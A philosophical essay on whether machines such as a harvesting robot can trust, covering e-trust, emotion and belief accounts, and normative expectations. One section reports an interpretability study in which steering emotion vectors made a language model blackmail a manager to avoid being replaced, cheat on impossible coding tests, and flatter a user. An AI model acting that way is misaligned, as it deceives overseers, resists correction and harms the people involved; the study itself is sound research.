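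Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the risk differently. When a plan fails, the agent doesn't achieve its goal, and it has wasted resources and missed other opportunities. Sometimes the failure also harms a further goal, such as keeping a good reputation. The robot can lose in all of these ways. If the haulier doesn't come, the grain gets wet, the robot has used up its battery waiting for him, and it has turned down someone who would have come. So if vulnerability only means that an agent's goals can be harmed, machines can be vulnerable.

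A critic will reply that the farm, not the robot, bears these losses, since the robot will start on the next field in the same condition as before. An engineer might try to give the robot something of its own to lose. If it could recharge only after the farm had sold dry grain, for example, a few failures would shut it down for good.

Appealing to shutdown doesn't settle the matter, because shutting down is a loss to the robot only if it has the goal of staying on or if shutting down is bad for it in some other way. If staying on is just another goal, the critic can ask why the robot should mind missing that one either. Otherwise, the critic has to explain how else things can be bad for the robot. Many people would say that this requires feeling, which would make the argument about emotion rather than goals.

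A critic who says that trust requires a stake should not also require the trustor to fear harm to itself. A dying woman may trust her brother to look after her dog, although nothing he does after her death can hurt her. She has a stake because she cares about the dog. So giving a machine a body or a battery to protect is not obviously the right way to give it a stake.

### A kind of trust designed for machines

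The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo avoids these difficulties by defining trust without reference to caring. In *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, she assumes that artificial agents have no mental states, feelings or emotions, but always act to achieve some goal. She calls trust in digital settings "e-trust" and focuses on e-trust between artificial agents. In one of her examples, a drone's data-collecting system trusts a broadcasting system to pass on its images without altering them or sending them to the wrong people.

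The trustor first assesses the other agent's trustworthiness by dividing the number of that agent's successful actions by the total number it has performed towards a similar goal, then compares the result with a threshold. The threshold must exceed a minimum that reflects how well the trustor would do alone, because otherwise it would gain nothing by relying on another agent. Taddeo also sets the threshold higher than the average performance of the agents in the system.

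Suppose the robot can choose between four hauliers who have succeeded in 95%, 90%, 80% and 75% of their jobs. The average is 85%, so the robot could trust only the first two. Oddly, if all four had succeeded in 95% of their jobs, none would be above average, and the robot couldn't trust any of them.

A haulier without a record can't be trusted. Taddeo compares two agents without records to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first deal with each other without trust. But an agent can trust a stranger based on what the stranger has done for others.

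So far, this is close to what the purchasing program does. Taddeo's more unusual claim is that e-trust is a property of a relation between two agents, rather than a relation itself. She calls it a second-order property because it doesn't belong directly to the agents. When a buyer, A, purchases goods, g, from a seller, B, the relation is the purchase, P(A, B, g), which they could make with or without trust. E-trust is a property of that purchase, written T(P(A, B, g)). A purchase has this property if the buyer has chosen the seller rationally, because of the seller's trustworthiness, and so saves effort by not having to do the work itself, research the seller or supervise what the seller does.

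Taddeo argues that if trust were a relation between two agents, T(A, B), a buyer who trusted a seller on eBay would have to trust him in everything, even as a lawyer or an astronaut. This is a good argument against a two-place relation, but most philosophers already treat trust as having at least three places, including what one agent trusts the other to do. Their view avoids the problem without making trust a property of the purchase.

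Primiero and Kosolosky's *The Semantics of Untrustworthiness* gives another reason for attaching trust to what passes between the agents. After a weekend in London with Bob, Alice needs to catch a train. Bob tells her when it leaves, but he has forgotten that the timetable has changed. He then recommends a taxi, although he knows the Underground is faster, because he hopes she will miss the train and stay another day. Alice should reject both pieces of advice, but the first was a mistake and the second was a lie. Saying only that Alice doesn't trust Bob would lose this difference, so Primiero and Kosolosky say that she *mistrusts* the first message and *distrusts* the second. They apply the same idea to a bank's server, which might let a customer correct a mistyped birth date but should block someone who seems to be guessing passwords.

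Taddeo measures the level of e-trust, y, by the share of its resources, x, that the trustor uses:

y = (1 − 2x)³

If the robot uses none of its resources to check on the haulier or replace him, x is 0 and e-trust is 1, the maximum. If it uses a quarter of them, e-trust falls to 0.125, and at half it is 0. Above half, e-trust is negative, which Taddeo calls e-distrust, and it reaches −1 when the robot uses everything it has. She allows other odd exponents in place of 3, to reflect how friendly the surroundings are.

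The formula makes e-trust easy to measure because an outsider can observe how much time and energy a machine uses. But that use can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. If the robot's phone breaks, it can no longer check on the haulier, so it uses less of both and its level of e-trust goes up. Taddeo's definition partly addresses this problem, since the robot must still have chosen the haulier for his trustworthiness. Even so, the formula measures how little the robot supervises him, not how trustworthy it judges him to be.

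Taddeo has shown that machines can have something that gives them one of the main benefits people get from trust, which is being able to hand over a task and get on with something else. Whether this is trust or only efficient reliance depends on whether an engineer can supply the goals that trust requires.

### Working towards someone else's goal

People often trust each other while pursuing goals that aren't their own. Daniel's employer told him to settle the budget, and he may have had no personal interest in it. He needed Martin's figures to do it and trusted Martin to come, so a goal that somebody else assigns can be enough for trust.

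In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante holds that one can rationally trust only in relation to a goal, and that it is crucial for the trustor to specify that goal. He doesn't say that the trustor must have come up with it. Kearns's condition that the other's action must serve one of the trustor's *own* ends seems stricter, but Daniel meets it too once he has made the budget his own concern.

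Daniel had his own reasons for accepting the task. He wants his salary, and perhaps he takes pride in his work. He could have refused, whereas the robot has no other goals that would give it a reason to accept or refuse anything. But trust can't require goals with no outside origin, because then people couldn't trust either. Daniel didn't choose to need money, and his parents probably influenced any pride he takes in his work.

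What Daniel does with the goal matters more. A clerk in the same job might have resigned and no longer care about the work. He asks Martin for the figures only because the procedure requires it, and when Martin doesn't come, the clerk writes "figures missing" on the form and goes home. He had the same assignment as Daniel and may have made the same forecast, but it is hard to see what he trusted Martin for, since the budget was still only his employer's goal.

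A machine could easily do better than the clerk. The robot looks for another haulier without being told to, and an agent with an instruction from a user might do the same. But such a machine would only be relying on others without trusting them, as Ruth did with Martin.

Researchers could test whether an instruction even works as a goal in an agent built on a language model. They could tell the agent to keep the wheat dry, then have the first haulier cancel and fill the agent's inbox with messages about other jobs. They would repeat this many times with different obstacles and count how often the agent still gets the wheat covered. They would also have to check that it can do each step separately, because otherwise a low score might only show that it is bad at finding hauliers. A high score across many obstacles would be good evidence that the instruction is working as a goal, since a habit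 from training would probably fail in some of the unfamiliar cases.

The researchers could then tell the agent to let the wheat get wet. If it pursues this just as steadily, its goal comes from the instruction and not from any lasting concern about wheat. The goal could still be real, since Daniel would also have drawn up a different budget if his employer had asked for one. But even if the agent did perfectly on both tests, we still wouldn't know whether it minds when the haulier lets it down. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for years without giving us reason to think it dislikes the cold.

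## Does trust need emotion, and could a machine have it?

Some philosophers think that trust is an emotion, or something close to one. A farmer whose haulier fails to come may be angry with him, uneasy when she next books him and relieved when his lorry turns up, whereas the harvesting robot just looks for another haulier. If these philosophers are right, the robot could have a goal, a detailed model of the haulier and an accurate forecast of what he will do, and still not trust him.

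### Trust as a way of seeing someone

Karen Jones, a philosopher whose view is almost the opposite of Andrew Jones's, argued in 1996 that trust is an attitude of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. The trustor also expects the other person to respond to the thought that she is counting on him. By optimism, Karen Jones means a way of seeing the other person that affects what the trustor notices, suspects and infers, not a high estimate of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as writing that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another".

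Suppose Martin is ten minutes late for a meeting. Daniel, who trusts Martin, assumes his train is late. A colleague who distrusts Martin assumes he couldn't be bothered to come. Ruth assumes nothing about his motives, but she knows that people who are ten minutes late often don't turn up at all. All three have the same evidence, but Daniel's interpretation leaves him open to harm, because if Martin is avoiding the meeting, Daniel will be the last to realise.

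Bernd Lahno, another philosopher, calls an attitude emotional if it is a general pattern in how someone perceives the world or some part of it. In his view, a trusting person sees the situation as one in which shared values or norms motivate both her and the person she trusts. She also takes a participant attitude towards him, which roughly means treating him as someone to deal with rather than something to manage. Lahno thinks this pattern partly determines how good or bad outcomes seem to her and what she will believe, so her forecast of what he will do is partly a product of her trust.

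Lahno therefore thinks that institutions should let people experience their interests and values as shared. Supplying more information or punishing those who let others down could create trust if trust were a forecast, but he thinks such measures reduce risk without producing trust. This fits the case of the dredging client, whose research improved the forecast but did not lead to trust. Nothing in the company's records would have made the client see the two of them as working for the same thing.

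### Why trust resists evidence

Both accounts are meant to explain why people can be slow to accept evidence against someone they trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares trust with anger. A woman who is furious with her mother dwells on whatever justifies her anger and can see the rest only after she calms down. Similarly, a woman who trusts her mother focuses on her mother's good qualities and overlooks signs that she is untrustworthy.

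Ruth and Daniel both started with a record of Martin attending eighteen meetings out of twenty. Suppose he now misses five in a row and gives an excuse each time. Ruth counts every absence, so her estimate falls to 18 out of 25, or 72%. Daniel accepts four of the excuses and leaves those absences out, so his estimate falls only to 18 out of 21, or 86%. Because he still thinks well of Martin, he is also more likely to accept the next excuse. Karen Jones calls this "affective looping", in which an emotional state gives grounds for its own continuation. She thinks only accounts that treat trust as an affective attitude can explain it properly.

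This counts against the idea that trust is a forecast, because a forecast should follow the evidence. If Daniel were estimating attendance to order lunch, leaving out four absences would be a mistake. But giving Martin the benefit of the doubt seems to be part of trusting him.

However, a forecaster can also resist evidence for good reasons. Suppose Daniel is 99% sure that Martin is honest, and then someone accuses Martin of fiddling his expenses. Daniel thinks that 50% of dishonest employees attract an accusation like this, compared with 2% of honest ones. He should now be about 80% sure that Martin is honest, whereas someone who had started at 50% should drop to about 4%. Daniel can remain fairly confident in Martin through calculation alone.

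But if a second person independently makes the same accusation, the estimate for Daniel should fall to about 14%. A strong opinion delays a forecaster's change of mind but does not prevent it. Someone in an affective loop might instead decide that the two accusers are working together. So the best evidence for Karen Jones's view comes from people who keep finding new excuses, not from people who are just slow to change their minds.

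Even this evidence is not decisive. Supporters of a political party also explain away facts that embarrass it, and nobody concludes that their opinions about its tax policy are emotions. An emotion such as loyalty may make them hold on to those opinions. If so, trust could also be a belief that emotions protect.

### The case for belief

Pamela Hieronymi, Benjamin McMyler and Arnon Keren think trust is a belief that the other person is trustworthy. They can accept that feelings often accompany trust. One argument for their view is that it seems impossible to trust someone while believing them untrustworthy. If trust is a belief, anyone who did this would knowingly believe a contradiction.

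Hieronymi's argument starts from what people want when they want someone's trust. Suppose Martin asks Daniel, "Do you trust me?" and Daniel replies, "I've decided to, because we have to work together." Martin could fairly complain that this is not full trust. The usefulness of trusting Martin is no reason to think he is trustworthy, and the more Daniel needs such reasons to make up for his lack of confidence, the less he trusts Martin. Trust resembles belief in this way, since people can't believe something just because the belief would be useful.

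But many emotions work this way too. A man who would be better off without his fear of dogs can't drop it for that reason, and a bribe would not make him afraid of a rabbit. Hieronymi's argument is therefore strong evidence that people can't choose to trust, but weak evidence that trust is a belief rather than an emotion.

The argument about contradiction is a greater threat to the emotional view. Emotions can persist after the matching belief has gone, as with the passengers who know that flying is safe but still grip the armrest. If trust is an emotion, some people should trust a man they believe to be a crook. Distrust does seem to conflict with belief in this way. As Karen Jones points out, a woman can believe that a man is trustworthy and still distrust him, perhaps because he has hurt her before. Clear cases of trust that outlasts belief are harder to find. A woman who has read a swindler's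 criminal record might still feel at ease with him and catch herself about to lend him money. Some would call this trust, while others would say she only likes him.

Holton offers a different kind of counterexample, in which a woman trusts a friend to be sincere without believing that he will be. If she already believed he would be sincere, she would arguably not need to trust him. A defender of the belief view could reply that she is only giving him a chance, as the parents do when they lend their teenager the car.

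Keren tries to explain resistance to evidence without appealing to emotion. On his account, a trustor believes that the other person is trustworthy and treats this as a reason not to take precautions, such as watching him closely or weighing the evidence about him. Daniel doesn't phone reception to ask whether Martin has arrived, so he misses evidence that Ruth would have found. This explanation works well for trust but less well for distrust. A suspicious employer checks on her staff constantly and still interprets everything they do in the worst light, so a reluctance to look can't explain why her distrust persists.

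A program could easily follow Keren's rule by no longer checking on suppliers it rated as trustworthy. This would save effort, as Taddeo's e-trust does, and would require a belief and a policy but no emotion.

The two sides may also be closer than they seem, because it is not clear what a belief is. In *Response to Nancy Daukas* (2012), Karen Jones recalls that she once regarded belief as the easy half of the contrast with emotion. But the more she thought about emotions, she writes, "the more I felt my grip on belief weakening". If believing that Martin is honest involves being disposed to notice some things and dismiss others, a machine that fully held this belief would already have much of what trust requires on the emotional view.

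### Reasoned evaluation and gut reaction

Castelfranchi thinks trust can involve both reasoning and affect, and that designers of emotional programs have neglected parts of each. His *Affective Appraisal versus Cognitive Evaluation in Social Emotions and Interactions* (2000) uses trust to illustrate the difference between a "true" cognitive evaluation and an affective appraisal, which is intuitive and implicit.

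Suppose the farm manager is choosing between two hauliers. She thinks the first is competent because he has a large lorry and good references. This is an evaluation, a set of beliefs that she can state and defend, and she would give it up if the references turned out to be forged. She warmed to the second haulier as soon as she heard his voice on the phone, though she has no such reasons for preferring him. This is an appraisal. It might come from his resemblance to an uncle she was fond of, perhaps without her knowing it.

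The purchasing program's 0.75 resembles an appraisal in that it comes from past experience and the program can't give reasons for it. But the 0.75 affects only whether the program places an order, whereas the manager's warmth also affects how she hears the second haulier's answers, which questions she forgets to ask and how soon she hangs up.

Castelfranchi's formulas for hope and fear left out how these emotions feel, and he admits that researchers have no model of what feeling something means, why it needs a body, or what it contributes.

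### How emotions change trust in people

Feelings can influence whom people trust even when those feelings are about something else. A man who is still angry about a parking fine, for example, may trust a new colleague less. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005), in *Feeling and believing*, report five experiments on these incidental emotions. Happiness and gratitude increased trust, and anger reduced it.

An emotion's effect on trust depended on who or what seemed to be in control, as well as on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Anger, gratitude and happiness affected trust significantly more than pride, guilt or sadness did. Anger and gratitude usually concern what another person has done, and happiness involves little sense of anyone being in control. Pride and guilt concern one's own actions, while sadness often concerns circumstances that nobody controls. Dunn and Schweitzer suggest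 that people more easily mistake an emotion for a reaction to the person they are judging when that person could have caused that kind of emotion.

The effect disappeared when participants were aware of where their emotion came from or knew the trustee very well. Both limits fit the belief view. Participants seem to have treated their feelings as evidence about the trustee and to have discounted that evidence once they saw it was irrelevant. Karen Jones could reply that trust is an emotion about a particular person, so we shouldn't expect a parking fine to produce or destroy it. But in that case, the experiments show that other emotions influence trust without showing that trust is itself an emotion.

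Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence. The amygdala, a small region on each side of the brain, helps people react quickly to threats. In *The Human Amygdala in Social Judgment* (1998), Ralph Adolphs, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio studied three people with damage to both sides. The three rated strangers' faces as more approachable and trustworthy than other participants did, especially the faces others found most suspicious. They did not have this difficulty when judging people from verbal descriptions. This seems to fit Castelfranchi's distinction, since their quick appraisals were impaired but they could still evaluate someone from stated facts.

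Jack van Honk and colleagues (2013) tested people with damage to only the basolateral part of the amygdala in a trust game. These participants gave strangers almost twice as much money as healthy participants did, but they did not expect to get more back or consider people more trustworthy. They also took no unusual risks when no other person was involved.

These results are a problem for the view that trust is itself an emotion, because damage to a region involved in emotion made people act more trustingly. The amygdala may matter more for suspicion than for trust, and people may rely on strangers more freely when nothing makes them wary. But damage this specific is very rare, so the studies are small, and the amygdala is only one of many regions involved in emotion. Also, as in other trust games, people who hand over more money don't necessarily trust more.

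### Does the emotion have to be felt?

Karen Jones and Lahno describe trust by how it affects a person's attention, inferences and value judgements. A program could have a state with similar effects, a *functional* emotion, whether or not it felt anything. A *felt* emotion also involves consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to have it. Engineers can try to build trust if it requires only a functional emotion. If it requires a felt one, nobody can say whether a machine trusts without first determining whether it is conscious.

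Suppose the haulier has made 27 of his 30 deliveries to the farm. The next time, he doesn't come and the wheat gets wet. A week later, the robot needs him again, and he messages that he is "running a bit behind".

The robot as described so far lowers its estimate from 90% to 87% (27 out of 31) and books him as before. When his message arrives, it looks up how often he has come after sending similar ones. It interprets the message just as it would have before the failure, so neither Karen Jones nor Lahno would find much emotion in the robot.

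Now suppose an engineer adds a number called "wariness", which jumps after a failure and falls a little with each good delivery. When wariness is high, the robot checks the lorry's position every ten minutes, recalls the haulier's failures before his successes and takes a vague message to mean that he isn't coming. When it is low, the robot doesn't check and takes the same message to mean that there is traffic. If wariness was low enough before a failure, the robot also looks for an outside cause. It finds that a road was flooded that afternoon, attributes the failure to the flood and leaves it off the haulier's record. The robot's favourable view of him has then led it to discount evidence against that view, which is the loop that Karen Jones describes.

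The number changes how the robot makes its forecasts, so it is not a forecast. But a weather program could contain the same sort of number. After a run of dry days, the program might give less weight to falling pressure and attribute any recorded rain to a faulty gauge. Nobody would say that it had come to trust the sky, because it would just be a biased forecaster.

The missing part is goodwill. For Karen Jones, trusting someone involves optimism about what they want and care about, and the sky has no wants or cares. To have the functional version of what she describes, the robot must read the haulier's behaviour as a sign of his motives, for instance by concluding that he sat in traffic for an hour because he was determined to get there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether trust involves optimism about motives such as goodwill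 or only about the trustee taking care of things. If trust requires optimism about goodwill, the robot is harder to build, but not impossible, because robots can already attribute beliefs and intentions to people in simple tests.

On the felt reading, none of this is enough. Two robots could phone the haulier equally often and read his messages in the same way, although one felt uneasy and the other felt nothing. No generally accepted test would tell them apart. Philosophers who think consciousness depends only on how a system is organised would say a rich enough version of wariness might itself be felt, in which case the two readings could agree about the robot. Those who think feeling needs a living body would say the robot feels nothing, however its software works.

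People can trust someone without feeling anything at the time, so human trust supports the felt reading less than one might expect. Daniel asked Martin to come to the meeting and then forgot about it, so he felt nothing in particular about Martin while he trusted him. A woman asleep on a night train trusts the driver without feeling anything. A defender of the felt reading therefore has to say that trust requires only the capacity for certain feelings, such as hurt if the other person lets one down.

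Suppose an illness has left a man with hardly any feelings. He still leaves his children with his sister, doesn't think to check on her and assumes there is a good explanation when she is late. Most people would probably say that he trusts her. If they are right, this pattern of reliance matters more than the feeling. But he may still care about his children in a way that the robot doesn't care about its wheat. The example therefore weakens the claim that trust must be felt, but trust may still require that something matters to the trustor.

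### Programs with emotions built in

Researchers were designing functional emotions long before language models existed. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that any system with several goals and limited attention needs a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens, and that emotions do this for people. In *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher similarly argued that robots coping with many motives in a changing world would need mechanisms that give rise to emotional states.

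The harvesting robot could use such an interruption. If it is cutting the next field when the haulier cancels, it should stop and deal with the wet grain before it finishes the row. But a flat tyre could interrupt it in the same way. Castelfranchi objected in 2000 that human emotions are "rich mental states, not simple reactive mechanisms". Shame, for instance, involves beliefs and goals about what other people think of us. By the same standard, a robot that stopped work whenever someone let it down would have only a small part of what people have when they lose trust.

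### Emotion representations in a language model

Simon's successors designed emotional states into their programs. Language models seem to acquire something similar by learning to predict human writing, since an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for such states in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

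The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion was an "emotion vector", a pattern that is stronger when that emotion is relevant to the text.

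The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. It tended to prefer those that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. One of its favourites was to "be trusted with something important to someone", though this is a preference for being trusted, not for trusting others. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and strengthening the "hostile" vector had the opposite effect.

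Changing a vector in this way is called steering, and it tests whether the pattern influences behaviour or only accompanies it. In one scenario, the model played an office assistant that learns another program will soon replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. In another, the model had to write code for a test so strict that the only way to pass was to cheat. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model blackmailed the manager or cheated.

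| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same tendency across seven impossible coding tasks, where cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly boosted. The extra cheating did not always come with emotional language. In one example, the model's written reasoning was calm while the vector made it more likely to cheat. So these patterns affect the model's behaviour as well as the tone of its writing.

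Sofroniew and colleagues report related findings from other groups. Wu and colleagues extracted emotion features that predicted how people rate the emotional content of words in several languages. Wang and colleagues traced emotional expression to particular components of a model and altered the expression by changing those components.

Of the three behaviours that Sofroniew and colleagues studied most closely, the nearest to trust was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In one example, a user claimed to have made paintings that predicted the future, and the model normally suggested politely that these were coincidences. With the "loving" vector boosted, it said that the paintings might show "extraordinary intuition". With the vector suppressed, it questioned the user's memory more bluntly. The model gave a more charitable account of the same evidence when the vector was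 stronger, much as Daniel does with Martin's absences. But the researchers measured what the model wrote to the user, and people often flatter others without believing what they say.

Trust also has to last, but the emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or writing at that moment, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The researchers tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on conversations in which a speaker hid an emotion or talked about something else. It identified the emotion correctly in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of conversation, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and the passages it responded to had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations.

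The lack of a constantly active state may not matter much. Daniel's trust in Martin isn't constantly active either, but he can recall it when someone mentions Martin. A language model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, and when a text returned to a person whose emotion it had already described, the vector for that emotion became active again. The model also represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. Its representation of the other speaker's emotions seems to include something about how the current speaker might react, which is closer to an attitude towards another person. If an agent built on such a model reread its log of the haulier's failure before each booking, it might become wary again each time.

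To find out, researchers could give the agent the message about "running a bit behind", steer its emotion vectors in different directions, and measure whether it checked on the haulier more often and what it inferred about his motives. They would also need to give it an equally vague weather report, because if steering changed its reading of the report just as much, the agent would only have become more pessimistic in general.

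Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions". They say these may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model has any subjective experience. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, likewise states that the findings do not show whether language models feel anything. It compares the model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well.

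A critic could use this comparison to argue that a model can represent an assistant who trusts a haulier without trusting anyone itself. An actor who plays Othello convincingly represents a man who trusts Iago, but he needn't trust the actor playing Iago, and he loses nothing when Iago betrays Othello. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever it represents about that character affects what it really does. An agent that played a trusting assistant could book a real haulier and leave real wheat in the rain. The actor, though, also trusts some people and not others in his own life, and nobody has shown that the model has anything like that apart from the characters it plays.

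## Does trusting mean holding the other to something?

Daniel felt let down by Martin, and he thought he had a right to feel that way because Martin had said he would come. Many philosophers think this thought matters more to trust than the feeling does. In their view, trust involves a normative expectation, so Daniel was holding Martin to what he had said.

Nickel argues that a failed forecast can't produce Daniel's kind of reaction by itself. Someone who thinks an event is likely isn't necessarily mistaken if it doesn't happen, since unlikely things do happen. At most, she should revise her estimate, and she may be curious or puzzled. Nickel infers that if she is angry, she had more than a forecast. Missing a goal doesn't explain the reaction either, since Ruth had the same goal as Daniel but didn't think Martin owed her an explanation.

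### What the trustor must be able to do

In 1986, Baier first defined trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible ill will, which the trustor doesn't expect. To trust in this sense, an agent must be open to harm, understand that the other could wish it harm, and stay within the other's power anyway. The definition doesn't mention any norm, and betrayal comes in only when the trustor discovers that the good will was missing. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen reports Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, without expecting good will. Such a patient seems to hold the doctor to a standard.

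Holton's account uses a distinction drawn by P. F. Strawson. A nurse who restrains a delirious patient takes what Strawson called the objective attitude. She treats the patient as someone to manage, and doesn't resent his insults. If a colleague insults her, she takes a participant attitude, because she regards the colleague as answerable for what he says. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to the participant attitude, and Strawson called them reactive attitudes. For Holton, to trust someone is to rely on him while taking the participant attitude toward him, which includes being ready to feel betrayed if he fails and grateful if he doesn't. A machine would need the same readiness in order to trust, so this account is probably the hardest for it to meet.

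Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, someone knowingly depends on another person and predicts that he will do what she needs, as Ruth did with Martin. In affective trust, she also expects him to be moved by knowing that she depends on him, and she would blame him if he knew and didn't care. Affective trust therefore requires beliefs about what the other person knows. The harvesting robot could message the haulier that it has no other way to cover the grain, record that he now knows this, and raise its estimate of the chance that he will come. But that would still be a forecast of how people respond to messages, and affective trust also requires the robot to think that he *ought* to respond.

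Katherine Hawley's account is easier to program. For her, trusting someone to do something means believing that he has a commitment to do it and relying on him to keep it. She also points out that failing to trust someone isn't the same as distrusting him. Suppose the robot gives each of two hauliers a 10% chance of coming tonight. The first has promised to come but usually breaks his promises. The second lives a long way off and has never heard of the farm. The robot would have reason to distrust the first but not the second. If it stored only the two probabilities, it could not tell these cases apart, and if trust were just a probability, there would be no difference between them. This is a good argument that trust involves beliefs about commitments, or something like them.

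Nickel's 2007 account, as Viehoff describes it, requires the trustor to believe that the other has an obligation and will conform to it. By 2011, Nickel required only something weaker, which he calls entitlement. One of his examples comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone service once cut off local calls after three minutes, so residents developed a convention that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. Nickel thinks the person waiting is entitled to rely on the caller, although the caller has no duty to ring. He also says that someone who bets on heads has no grounds for anger at a coin that lands tails, but does have grounds for anger at a coin that a vending machine won't accept, because coins are supposed to work in vending machines. So a trustor must be able to distinguish what is supposed to happen from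 what will probably happen.

### A program that records broken promises

Software can distinguish a broken commitment from a surprise, at least in its records. In a multi-agent system, programs deal with one another, often under rules that another program enforces. Suppose a haulage exchange works this way. When the haulier accepts the robot's job, the exchange stores who has to do what, for whom and by when. If the cover hasn't arrived by six o'clock, the exchange marks the commitment as broken, fines the haulier £50 and bars him from new jobs for a month. It does this whether the robot had put the chance of his coming at 95% or 5%.

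A speed camera also detects breaches and sets off fines, but nobody thinks it resents drivers. One difference is that resentment responds to the attitude behind an act. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only if he did it out of contempt. A good excuse can therefore remove resentment without making up for the loss. A resentful person also wants something from the wrongdoer, such as an apology, and may forgive him once she gets it.

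An engineer could build much of this into the exchange. It could ask the haulier for his reasons, cancel the fine if a flood had closed the road, double it if he had taken a better-paid job, and lift the ban if he apologised. It would still feel nothing and make no demand of its own. If the operators changed the rules to fine hauliers for arriving on time, the exchange would enforce the new rule just as readily. Daniel couldn't start resenting Martin for being punctual just because his employer told him to.

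This difference is decisive for Holton, who holds that relying on someone without any readiness to feel betrayed is not trust. It may not matter on Hawley's account, which requires only believing that someone has a commitment and relying on them to keep it. The robot does both if the entry in the exchange counts as a belief and the robot plans around it. Resentment would then be a common result of broken trust but not part of trust.

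How people behave gives this some support. A very forgiving woman may trust her brother to keep a promise and feel no resentment when he breaks it. But she still thinks he did something wrong, or she would have nothing to forgive. The robot would need to make that judgement too, but the word "broken" in its records may be only a label that triggers a fine.

The fine reduces the robot's risk without producing trust, as Lahno says of punishments in general. Jeff Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, thinks there should be penalties for breaking trust, because without them trust would be an empty agreement. But he keeps penalties out of his definition of trust, because one must define trust before saying what the penalties are for.

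### Programs that stand in for people

Buechner had earlier worked with Herman Tavani on an account of trust meant to apply to both people and programs. They treat trust as a disposition that develops out of normative expectations. Agent A trusts agent B under these conditions:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do something.
2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A is disposed to expect, normatively, that B will do it responsibly.
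4. A's expectation can turn out to be mistaken.
5. Once the other conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

The last condition uses the word that the list is supposed to define, so the others have to do the work.

To show why trust needs a normative condition, Buechner describes Jack, who has done a task every time Jill asked him to. Jill knows nothing else about him. Buechner thinks she shouldn't trust him to do it again, because he may have done it only when he felt like it. But a forecaster would also want to know about Jack's motives before relying on his record. The example therefore shows only that a record can be a poor basis for a forecast. Hawley's contrast between distrust and a mere lack of trust is a better argument that trust is more than a forecast.

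Buechner and Tavani borrowed Margaret Urban Walker's idea of diffuse default trust so that they would not have to wait for philosophers to settle whether programs have minds. A traveller at an airport, for example, trusts mechanics she will never meet, unless she has some reason not to. Walker extends this trust to the ticket machine, which is a surrogate for the airline's staff. Buechner and Tavani treat programs the same way, and Buechner says that people can make a program a surrogate trustor as well as a surrogate trustee. They then treat the program as having normative expectations because it stands in for people who have them.

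This works better for being trusted than for trusting. If a ticket machine swallows the traveller's money, she can hold the airline responsible, and the machine needn't understand anything. But when a surrogate expects something on someone's behalf, the expectation is that person's, so a program can play a part in someone's trust without trusting anyone itself. A bank may send an automatic letter saying it trusts that a customer will pay, but if anything trusts the customer, it is the bank. Similarly, if the robot books a haulier on the farm manager's behalf and the haulier doesn't come, he lets down the manager, not the robot.

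### Can a machine understand "I"?

Buechner now argues that no program could trust in its own right. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent can trust only if it can have normative expectations.
2. To have a normative expectation, an agent must understand that it is the one who has it. This takes a first-person point of view and an understanding of "I" and "me".
3. Nobody can understand these words without being acquainted with their own self, a claim that Buechner takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke.
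4. Nobody can program a self, or a simulation of one, into an artificial agent.
5. So no artificial agent can trust.

The title of his article refers to people who rely on programs, but his argument rules out programs as both trusters and trustees. He argues that a program can't be a trustee in its own right because it could know that a certain agent was responsible for a task, but not that it was that agent. Ryan's argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020) covers only trustees. He says that nobody can hold AI responsible for its actions, so on a normative account nobody can trust it. This leaves open whether AI could hold people responsible, as a four-year-old can hold her father to a promise even though she isn't answerable for much herself.

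Buechner's best example comes from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, until he realises that he is the one making the mess. Announcements describing the culprit would not make him check his own trolley until he thought, "That's me." Buechner believes that a program can never have this thought. On his view, a program called Unit 7 could learn that Unit 7 was spilling grain without being able to learn that it was Unit 7.

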